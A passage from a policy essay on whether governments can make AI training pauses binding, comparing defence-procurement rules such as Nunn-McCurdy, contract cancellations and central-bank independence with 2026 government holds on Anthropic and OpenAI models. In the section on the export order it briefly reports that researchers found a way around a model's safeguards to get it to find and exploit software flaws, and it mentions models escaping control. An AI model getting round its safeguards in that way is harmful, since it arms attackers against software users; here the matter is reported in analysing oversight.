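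The guarantee helped to pay for a civilian airliner that competed with another American airliner, the DC-10. Opponents such as Senator William Proxmire argued that a bankrupt Lockheed could keep making missiles under a court's supervision, so national security didn't require a rescue. They may well have been right, but the government was reluctant to test this because it relied on Lockheed for its submarine-launched missiles. An AI developer whose models are used in classified systems might likewise get government help that mostly benefits its consumer business.

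Lockheed repaid the loans, and the Treasury earned about $30 million in fees. Lockheed's shareholders fared worse, because the company still lost around $2.5 billion on the TriStar.

### The follow-on imperative

The political scientist James Kurth thought the Pentagon supported its contractors mainly through new orders. In the early 1970s he noticed that when a major aircraft or missile production line was about to run out of work, a new contract tended to arrive within about a year, usually for a similar but more advanced product. He called this the follow-on imperative. Lockheed's plant in Georgia went from the C-141 transport to the C-5A, and General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth went from the B-58 bomber to the F-111. Military evaluators had preferred Boeing's design in both competitions, although Lockheed's bid for the C-5A was cheaper.

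Kurth reasoned that a production line is hard to rebuild once its engineers and machinists have left, so officials don't want to let one close. Officials could worry about a long training halt for the same reason, because researchers with no models to train might leave.

But the pattern has more innocent explanations. A firm with an idle factory can afford to bid low, and it already knows how to build something similar. There were also so few large production lines, and so many contracts, that some would have matched by chance. Another political scientist, Eugene Gholz, pointed to Curtiss-Wright, one of the largest American manufacturers of the Second World War. It had plenty of political influence but failed to win new aircraft orders and soon stopped making aircraft.

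Kurth's claim holds up better for factories than for firms. The Fort Worth plant went on to build the F-16 and now builds the F-35, but General Dynamics sold it to Lockheed in 1993. If governments protect AI developers in the same way, they may care more about keeping the data centres and research teams busy than about who owns them.

### A law that presumes termination

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile rose sharply. At first the act only required the Pentagon to report large overruns, in the hope that bad publicity would force officials to reconsider. Senator John Tower had compared such reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. Congress added the presumption of termination in 2009.

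The law compares the cost per weapon with two baselines. The original baseline is the official estimate from the start of full development, and the current baseline is the latest revision of that estimate.

| Type of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
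| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more | The programme ends unless the Pentagon certifies it |

To save a programme after a critical breach, the Pentagon must certify five things:

1. The programme is essential to national security.
2. No cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements.
3. The new cost estimate is reasonable.
4. The programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it.
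5. Its managers can control further costs.

The Pentagon must then restructure the programme, and it normally has to withdraw its approval for the current stage and grant it again later.

### How often a breach ends a programme

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 39 critical breaches from 1997 to 2009. Its report *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) names only two programmes that the Pentagon didn't recertify, a naval missile-defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and adds two more cancellations, a presidential helicopter and a set of military radios. Counting the overlapping years only once, there were 53 critical breaches and four cancellations, or about one cancellation for every thirteen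 breaches.

The true rate could be about twice as high, because GAO lists four other programmes that ended after a breach but couldn't tell whether the breach was the reason. POGO, a watchdog group, also counts four terminations but compares them with the 37 breaches of both kinds since 2007. Its four probably include the naval system, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2001.

Making termination the default in 2009 doesn't seem to have changed much, since two of the four cancellations came earlier. But a low rate of cancellation doesn't prove that the Pentagon certifies bad programmes. As in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a weapon that has become far too expensive can still be worth more than the cost of finishing it.

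The law may also discourage overruns. Breaches of both kinds fell from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years starting in 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade starting in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). But the Service's earlier report said few analysts credited the law with lower cost growth.

### How programmes avoid the threshold

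Before 2006 the Pentagon could avoid a breach by revising the baseline. Suppose a weapon's estimated cost rises from 100 to 120, then to 140, then to 160, and officials adopt each new figure as the baseline. No single rise reaches 25 percent, so there is never a critical breach, even though the cost has risen 60 percent. To close this gap, Congress required costs to be compared with the original baseline as well, and 11 programmes immediately had significant breaches. An AI rule that compared each model only with the one before it would have the same weakness.

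The trigger can also go off for no good reason. The Pentagon once cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600 because it needed fewer of them. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17 percent, which was a significant breach. Managers can also avoid a critical breach by changing an order, as a Marine Corps programme reportedly did when it cut its planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58.

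The law covers only the largest category of conventional programmes, and those using a faster route for prototypes may not be covered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was using this route more, with at least $49 billion planned for 23 of the most expensive programmes on it. The Pentagon may have good reasons for this, but it shows how work can move out of a strict rule's reach without anyone breaking the rule.

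### Sentinel

Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III, which is more than 50 years old. Northrop won the contract in 2020 as the only bidder, because Boeing had withdrawn. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the programme had a critical cost breach. At the time it expected costs to rise by 37 percent, according to *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review as Costs Jump 81%* (Tirpak, 2024).

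On 8 July 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified that the Sentinel missile programme should continue. The Pentagon put the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate, even after reviewers had simplified the launch facilities. The cost per missile, including its share of development and construction, rose from $118 million to $214 million.

LaPlante had led the review and was also the official who decided whether Sentinel could move from one stage to the next. He had less to defend because the Pentagon had approved full development in 2020, before he took the job. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* (2024), he said the design of the launch facilities hadn't been mature enough at the time of that approval.

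LaPlante certified that Sentinel mattered more than the programmes that would lose money to pay for it, but nobody had chosen those programmes yet. This made the certification easier, because he did not have to say which programmes would lose money. The Air Force's vice chief of staff said that the extra costs would fall mostly after the next five years and that the trade-offs were "a decision for down the road".

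The reviewers considered four or five alternatives, including keeping the Minuteman III until 2070. They rejected each because it cost too much, failed to meet the military's requirements, or both. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because the Pentagon published no report of the review, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. The estimate also left out the missile's new warhead, which was expected to cost $15.9 billion.

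LaPlante withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme, which officials expected to take 18 to 24 months. On 5 December 2026, almost 29 months later, the new approval was near but had not come, according to Wolfe's *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (2026). In February, officials had said a new cost estimate wouldn't be ready until the end of the year (Defense One, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end*, 2026).

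Work on the missile has continued in the meantime, and the plan has changed a great deal. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos, but in 2025 it decided to build 450 new ones. It may put 120 of them on land it doesn't yet own (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026). The first flight has slipped by about four years to March 2028, and the Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned (GAO, *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities*, 2026).

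The law therefore made the Air Force rethink Sentinel but didn't stop it. It also took effect on the basis of a forecast. An Air Force official said in July 2024 that none of the cost growth had happened yet, and that the Pentagon knew about it because it had designed the launch facilities earlier than planned. Boeing and the FAA also had a forecast, of 15 more crashes, but did much less in response.

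### When the government did stop

The best-known cancellation is the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy. Their 1988 contract capped the government's payments at about $4.8 billion. By late 1990 the aircraft was overweight and behind schedule, and the companies said they couldn't finish it for that price. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney refused to pay more, partly because nobody could tell him the final cost, and the Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991.

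The American government can normally end a contract whenever it likes, if it pays the contractor's costs. But when the Navy cancelled the A-12, it said that the companies had defaulted and demanded about $1.35 billion back. They sued, and in 1998 a court ordered the government to pay them $1.2 billion. An appeals court overturned that decision, and the dispute later reached the Supreme Court. It ended in 2014, when the companies agreed to provide $400 million worth of aircraft and credits towards a ship. The lawsuit lasted 23 years, but it was about money, and the A-12 stayed cancelled throughout.

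The government treated the companies leniently after cancelling their aircraft. Within weeks it agreed to postpone the $1.35 billion repayment, which could have ruined McDonnell Douglas. The next year the Navy gave the same company a contract to develop a larger version of its F/A-18 fighter, much as Kurth would have predicted.

The Pentagon more recently cancelled OCX, software that Raytheon was writing to control the GPS satellites. OCX had a critical breach in June 2016, and the Pentagon recertified it that October, according to NUDT (2026), a Chinese military university. Raytheon delivered the system in 2025, nine years late. Tests then found problems that "would put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk", a Space Force commander told DefenseScoop (2026). The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026 (U.S. Space Force, *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning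 System Next Generation Operational Control*, 2026), after spending $6.27 billion.

OCX continued for almost ten years after the Nunn-McCurdy review let it proceed. The Space Force finally stopped it because of a test of the finished system and the risk that switching to it would damage something that already worked. The old control system was still running the satellites, according to Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion*, so the Space Force could do without the new one.

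The Pentagon can also refuse a delivery without cancelling the order. In July 2023 it stopped accepting new F-35 fighters because the software for their upgraded computers wasn't ready. Lockheed kept building them and parked them at its plant, as Boeing had done with the 737 MAX. The Pentagon started accepting them again a year later, with interim software good enough for training but not for combat. It held back about $5 million per aircraft until Lockheed finished the work.

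| Stop | What the government could use instead | What the contractor kept |
|---|---|---|
| A-12, 1991 | Older attack aircraft and the F/A-18 | Other contracts, and soon a new one for McDonnell Douglas |
| F-35 deliveries, 2023–24 | F-35s it already had | The production line, which kept running |
| OCX, 2026 | The old control system | Raytheon's other defence work |

In all three cases the government had an alternative, and the contractor lost a product or some income but remained a supplier. The A-12 was also easier to give up because the Cold War was ending. Sentinel also has a fallback, the Minuteman III, but that missile is ageing and no other company is building a replacement. A government with several AI developers could probably stop one in the same way, because it could use another developer's model or an older one. A government with a single champion would have only the older models,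 and would worry more about a foreign rival's newer ones.

The F-35 hold is the closest of the three to a deployment hold in AI, which likewise leaves the developer free to keep building.

### Suspension and debarment

The American government can also refuse to give a company new contracts, either by suspending it temporarily, usually during an investigation, or by debarring it, typically for up to three years. Officials are supposed to decide based on whether the company can be trusted now, and neither measure is officially a punishment. They can make exceptions when they have a compelling reason, and existing contracts normally continue.

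The largest contractors rarely face either measure, and when they do, it seldom covers the whole company. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents while the companies were competing for rocket launches. It also moved seven launches to Lockheed. But the rest of Boeing could still win contracts, the Air Force made exceptions when it needed a Boeing rocket, and the suspension ended after about 20 months. Boeing and Lockheed were the only companies that could launch large military satellites, and the Air Force wanted to keep both.

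Most companies on the government's exclusion lists are small, and many entries are individuals. That doesn't prove favouritism, because most contractors are small too. A large company can also fire the people responsible and set up a compliance programme, whereas the person responsible at a small company may be its owner. Large companies often sign agreements to make these changes and remain eligible for contracts. Still, both sides know that the government can replace a small supplier of boots much more easily than it can replace Boeing.

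A threat to cut off an AI developer that refused to pause would probably follow the same pattern. It would be believable against a start-up the government could do without, but much less believable against the developer whose models its agencies use every day.

### A similar rule for AI training

Suppose a law required a developer to halt training after a bad test result unless a named official certified that it should continue. The signature matters because it makes one person easier to blame. In an invented example, stopping would cost the official 20 in angry colleagues and lost influence. If training continues and there is an accident, he will bear blame of 30 if he merely did nothing, or 100 if he signed a certificate. He lets training continue as long as

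pB < S,

where p is the chance of an accident, B is the blame and S is what stopping would cost him. Without the signature he continues unless the chance of an accident is above 67 percent. With it, he stops at anything above 20 percent.

The rule would be weaker for a national champion, because stopping one would do the official more harm. If stopping it hurt him 60 percent as much as being blamed for an accident, he would sign at any risk below 60 percent. The rule would also be weaker if accidents took years to happen. If the official thought he had an even chance of leaving office first and escaping blame, he would sign for an ordinary private developer at any risk below 40 percent, up from 20 percent.

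Nunn-McCurdy's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The process can take 255 days from when a manager suspects a critical breach to the certification, while leading AI developers are often only a few months apart. Work also usually continues during the review. That is tolerable for a missile, since the Pentagon can stop paying later, but a developer could finish training a dangerous model before anyone had decided whether to allow it. An AI rule would need to halt training before the review begins.

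The main difference is that Nunn-McCurdy concerns cost, and an AI trigger would concern danger. Accountants can disagree about a missile's cost, but they are estimating the same sum of money, and nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. The government can also make up for a cost overrun by saving money elsewhere, whereas an AI accident might be impossible to undo.

A missile doesn't become more essential to national security because it costs more, so an official can weigh its importance against its price. But the same ability can make an AI model both important and dangerous. A spy agency would want a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks, and that skill would make the model a serious threat if it escaped control. If officials could override a halt by certifying that a model was essential to national security, the most dangerous models would often be the easiest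 to certify. An AI certificate would instead have to certify that the developer could control the model, and the official who signed it should preferably not work for an agency that wanted to use it.

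## What happened when governments and AI developers disagreed about stopping?

In 2026 the American government twice held back new AI models on security grounds. Earlier that year it had tried to cut Anthropic off from military work because the company wouldn't let the armed forces use its models without limits. These disputes are the most direct evidence so far of how a government behaves when it disagrees with an AI developer about stopping, although none was over a training halt and the government only weakly backs the two developers involved, Anthropic and OpenAI.

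### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to keep two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from all foreign nationals. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, The Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so within hours it began disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

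The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department sends such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the order. Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it can require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software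 isn't an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce the power to control remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and an American company had raised the concern with senior officials. The fear was that users could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so its interests are mixed.

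Anthropic complied with the directive to suspend access to Fable 5 but objected to it. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way to bypass the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The American and British governments had helped to test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and no tester had found a method that unlocked the model's dangerous abilities in general, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

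Anthropic didn't dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order met none of those criteria.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5, mainly to defend critical infrastructure, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on that model. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

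Anthropic had by then added new safeguards. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it had also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

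### Was the order political leverage?

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February. Just Security reports this as speculation and says Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and whether other companies' models posed it too. Commerce never published the order. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government had also let another company keep selling a similar capability. Before the order, the administration had loudly opposed restricting American AI exports.

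There is also a fair amount of evidence that the security concern was real. Mayer Brown found some public factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities. When Commerce relaxed the order, it started with organizations that defend infrastructure, which is what an official worried about security would do. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting one of its own releases at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only target for long.

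The two explanations are compatible, because officials can be sincerely worried about a model and also notice that its developer will promise a great deal to get it back online. Whatever the motive for the order, it gave officials leverage to secure an agreement that covered future models, which went well beyond repairing the flaw in Fable 5.

The secrecy of the hold may matter more than its motive for the credibility of a promise to pause. Outsiders could not check what had triggered the hold or what would end it, and the official who imposed it could lift it with another letter. A rival government would have learned that Washington can stop a model, but not what kind of danger would make it do so.

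Still, Commerce acted on a prediction. Anthropic knew of no case in which a bypass of Fable's safeguards had led to harm. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying despite its own forecast of more crashes. One reason for the difference may be that stopping Fable 5 was easier for the government. Americans could switch to another company's model within minutes, while grounding the 737 MAX meant parking hundreds of aircraft.

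### OpenAI's staged release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary way for developers and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used compulsion against Anthropic. OpenAI was next, on 26 June, when it announced GPT-5.6.

OpenAI showed the government what its new models could do. At the government's request, it then released them first to a "small group of trusted partners" and told officials who those partners were. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the company. Officials could object to any of these partners, so the arrangement was close to approving customers one by one.

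OpenAI protested mildly. It called the limited release a "short-term step", said it expected broader availability within weeks, and wanted a "repeatable process" for future models. The request for a repeatable process was the most pointed part, since it implied that the existing process was improvised.

The request had no obvious legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could follow a refusal. If an export order would cost a developer five times as much in lost sales as a staged release, the developer should agree to the request if it thinks refusal carries more than a 20 percent chance of an order. Most companies would probably have put that chance far lower before 12 June, but that was hard to justify two weeks later, with Fable 5 still offline. A voluntary system can therefore work quite well as long as developers remember the last time the government compelled one of them to act.

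Control over access changed several times in a month.

| Period | What applied | Who decided who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Voluntary cooperation | The developer |
| From 12 June | Licences for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce |
| From 26 June | Exemptions for Mythos 5; a staged release of GPT-5.6 | Commerce for Mythos 5; OpenAI for GPT-5.6, with officials informed of its choices |
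| From 1 July | Anthropic's promises to cooperate on current and future releases | Anthropic for its own models, unless Commerce reimposes the controls |

By July, Anthropic was again choosing its customers, but it had promised to agree with the government on how it would handle future releases. This arrangement is weaker than a licensing law because it rests on one company's promises and one department's letter, and the next commerce secretary could ignore it or ask for more. OpenAI's own decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn is better evidence about its willingness to stop than this arrangement is.

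### When the developer wanted the limits

In the third dispute, the developer wanted to restrict how the government used its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

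That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

Amodei argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

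| Stage | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Demand, 24 February 2026 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| First threat | To designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency |
| Second threat | To use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions |
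| Action, 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company |
| Action, 3 March | Hegseth signed a formal designation |

The two threats are hard to reconcile, as Lin observed, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, the only one that would have forced Anthropic to continue.

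Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. Trump announced the ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day, although the Defense Department gave itself six months to replace it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

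Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so the threatened loss was at least twenty times the loss from the contract alone. Anthropic still refused, which may be the best evidence that a private AI developer can keep a safety promise under heavy pressure.

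Anthropic's experience isn't evidence that a developer could survive any pressure. Its revenue was large enough by May that losing a few billion would have damaged the company without ruining it. Giving in would also have hurt Anthropic, because it had told its staff and customers that these limits were central to the company. Lin's injunction also arrived within a month and stopped most of the damage.

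The limits weren't quite absolute either. According to the department's negotiator, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception. The department took this as a demand for a veto over operations. Such an arrangement would also have made the limits easier to undo than they looked on paper, though Anthropic would have had to agree to each exception.

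### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously interfere with a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and disputes under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

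On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim under the first law and the Constitution. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and shown no real basis for expecting sabotage. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

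The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", which meant that good intentions were no defence.

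The rulings don't formally conflict, since they interpret different laws. Lin struck down one designation, and the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

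The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to a pause, though the court wasn't considering one. The department worried that Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working". The majority held that the law covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. A developer that withdrew a model after a bad safety test would arguably be doing that.

A training halt could raise the same problem. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch for models it has already delivered. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". On that reasoning, the military needs a continuing supply of new models, so a developer that sells to it and promises to stop training under certain conditions might be giving the government grounds to consider it a supply-chain risk.

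Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. If she is right about that, the ruling also weakens the promises of developers outside the case.

The department's supporters also have a reasonable point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. But Anthropic's two limits were written into its terms, so they were fairly predictable. A pause that depends on a future safety test would be much harder to plan around, so an army would have more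 reason to object to it.

Lin also found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the company has delivered it to the department's systems. This limits any deployment hold, because if Anthropic withdrew a dangerous model, ordinary customers would lose access, but the military could keep running its copy unless the government agreed to stop.

### What the government stopped and what kept running

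| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Military use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to stop | Commerce | The government | Anthropic |
| What they wanted to stop | Foreign access, which became all access | An immediate general release | Two military uses |
| By what power | An export order | A request | Contract terms |
| For how long | 18 days, with partial relief after 14 | Weeks, by OpenAI's estimate | In Anthropic's military terms from the start |
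| What ended it | New safeguards and promises about future releases | OpenAI planned a wider release while it negotiated a lasting process | The department began replacing Claude; the litigation continues |

The US government can clearly impose a deployment hold within hours, at least on a company that obeys. It didn't need shares in Anthropic, a new law or a court's permission. It therefore has the ability to keep a promise to hold back a dangerous American model, but its willingness is harder to judge from two holds that lasted weeks.

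Neither hold stopped training. The export order may have slowed research a little, because it kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for two weeks. But Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 as Commerce lifted the order, so its other work had evidently continued. A training halt would also have been much harder for Commerce to check.

Anthropic bore the cost of the June shutdown, and nothing suggests that Commerce compensated it. This also differs from the cases in which a state supported its champion. The order worked because the government had power over the company, not because it supported the company, and a private developer with no state backing could have received the same letter.

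The Defense Department, by contrast, wanted Anthropic to drop its limits. The government couldn't force the company to do so, or at least chose not to try, but it could make keeping the limits expensive. A state-backed developer would have more to lose in such a dispute because its government could threaten its loans, grants or expected rescue as well as its contracts. Officials could punish the developer without saying so by being slow to renew that support.

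### Would a government stake have changed these decisions?

No government stake existed in either company, so the answers here are inferences, not findings.

A small government stake in Anthropic probably wouldn't have prevented the June order. At its May revenue rate of nearly $47 billion a year, the company would earn about $2.3 billion in 18 days. A 5 percent owner's share of that would be about $116 million, and the actual loss would have been smaller because most of Anthropic's models were still running. Even $116 million is small compared with a serious national security concern. A stake might still have shortened the hold if officials disliked reading that they had damaged their own investment.

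In OpenAI's case, a government stake would probably have made the request even easier to refuse or to accept, depending on what rights came with it. With a passive stake like the one in Intel, OpenAI would have faced the same request from a slightly friendlier official. With a board seat, the government could have raised its concerns long before the launch, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement.

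Control would have mattered most in the military dispute, because the Defense Department wanted to use Claude. A 5 percent nonvoting stake would have paid dividends but left Hegseth with about as much leverage as he already had. A majority owner could have replaced Amodei, and a golden share with the right terms could have let the government overrule the two limits directly. Either would have spared the government a lawsuit it partly lost, and Anthropic's promise to its customers would have depended on whoever held the shares.

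A government stake in only one developer would also have made orders against the others harder to trust. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic in June, the order against Fable 5 would have taken an OpenAI competitor's best product off the market for almost three weeks. Even if Commerce had had excellent reasons, few people at Anthropic would have believed them, and the company would have had good cause to fight the next order in court instead of obeying it the same evening.

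## Which arrangements could make a pause binding?

A pause that one official can end with a letter, like the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, lasts only as long as that official wants. In other fields, governments have tried to limit their own discretion, often by giving a decision to someone they can't easily overrule. Several proposals for AI borrow from those attempts.

### Handing the decision to someone more cautious

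Central banks are the best-studied case. The economist Kenneth Rogoff set out the theory in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). Unexpected inflation raises output for a while, so a government that wants more output than the economy normally produces is tempted to create inflation. People come to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, which leaves the country with inflation and no extra output. Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

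In a simplified version of his model, output is

y = π − πᵉ + e

and whoever sets inflation tries to minimise

(y − k)² + wπ².

Here y is output compared with its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and e is a random shock to output. The government wants output to be k above normal, and w is the weight on avoiding inflation. Once people's expectations have caught up, the result is

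π = k/w − e/(1 + w) and y = we/(1 + w).

A larger w lowers average inflation, but the central bank then does less to cushion the economy against shocks. In the table, k is 4, a typical shock is 2, and the public's weight on inflation is 1.

| Who sets inflation | Weight on inflation | Average inflation | Fall in output after a bad shock | Average loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who shares the public's view | 1 | 4% | 1% | 18 |
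| A conservative central banker | 4 | 1% | 1.6% | 3.7 |
| Someone who cares only about inflation | Unlimited | 0% | 2% | 4 |

The losses omit an amount that is the same in every row. The conservative does best, and the fanatic does slightly worse because he lets every shock hit the economy in full. A body that can halt AI training should likewise be more cautious than the public, but it needs some interest in letting training resume. If it cared only about danger, it would never approve anything, and the government would soon look for a way around it.

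The evidence broadly supports independent central banks. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries. Among the rich ones, those whose laws gave the central bank more independence had lower inflation. In developing countries the law made little difference, but how often the governor was replaced did matter. The economist Adam Posen questioned whether independence causes low inflation. He argued that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation.

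### Who can dismiss the delegate?

Another economist, Bennett McCallum, objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the commitment problem. A government tempted to create inflation will also be tempted to replace the central banker who refuses. Delegation therefore helps only if the government would lose more than it gained by replacing him.

Turkey shows what happens when a government can too easily remove the head of an independent institution. In March 2021 President Erdoğan dismissed the central bank's governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank raised interest rates. Ağbal was the third governor dismissed in less than two years. Inflation passed 80 percent the following year. In the United States, President Trump announced in August 2025 that he was removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, and she sued to keep her post.

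An AI regulator would probably be easier to dismiss than a central banker. When Erdoğan dismissed central bank governor Ağbal, he faced immediate consequences, as Turkey's currency fell as much as 15 percent on the first trading day. If a government fired the official who had halted its champion's training, the champion's shares might well rise. Voters can also follow inflation in monthly public statistics, but they would have no regular measure of the danger from letting training resume.

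A central bank can build a reputation by repeatedly resisting a modest temptation, but an AI regulator might face an enormous one before it had any record of refusing. Giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms and allowing their dismissal only for misconduct would help, as would requiring the government to publish its reasons for overruling the regulator.

### Living wills and bail-in

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made their largest attempt to withdraw an implicit guarantee. They had rescued big banks because letting them collapse would have been worse, and the banks expected to be rescued again. The reforms were meant to limit the damage from a big bank's failure enough that governments could credibly refuse to rescue it.

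Large banks write living wills, which are plans for how the authorities could wind them down without a wider crisis. American regulators can penalise a bank whose plan is inadequate. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies until it fixed its plan, which it did within months.

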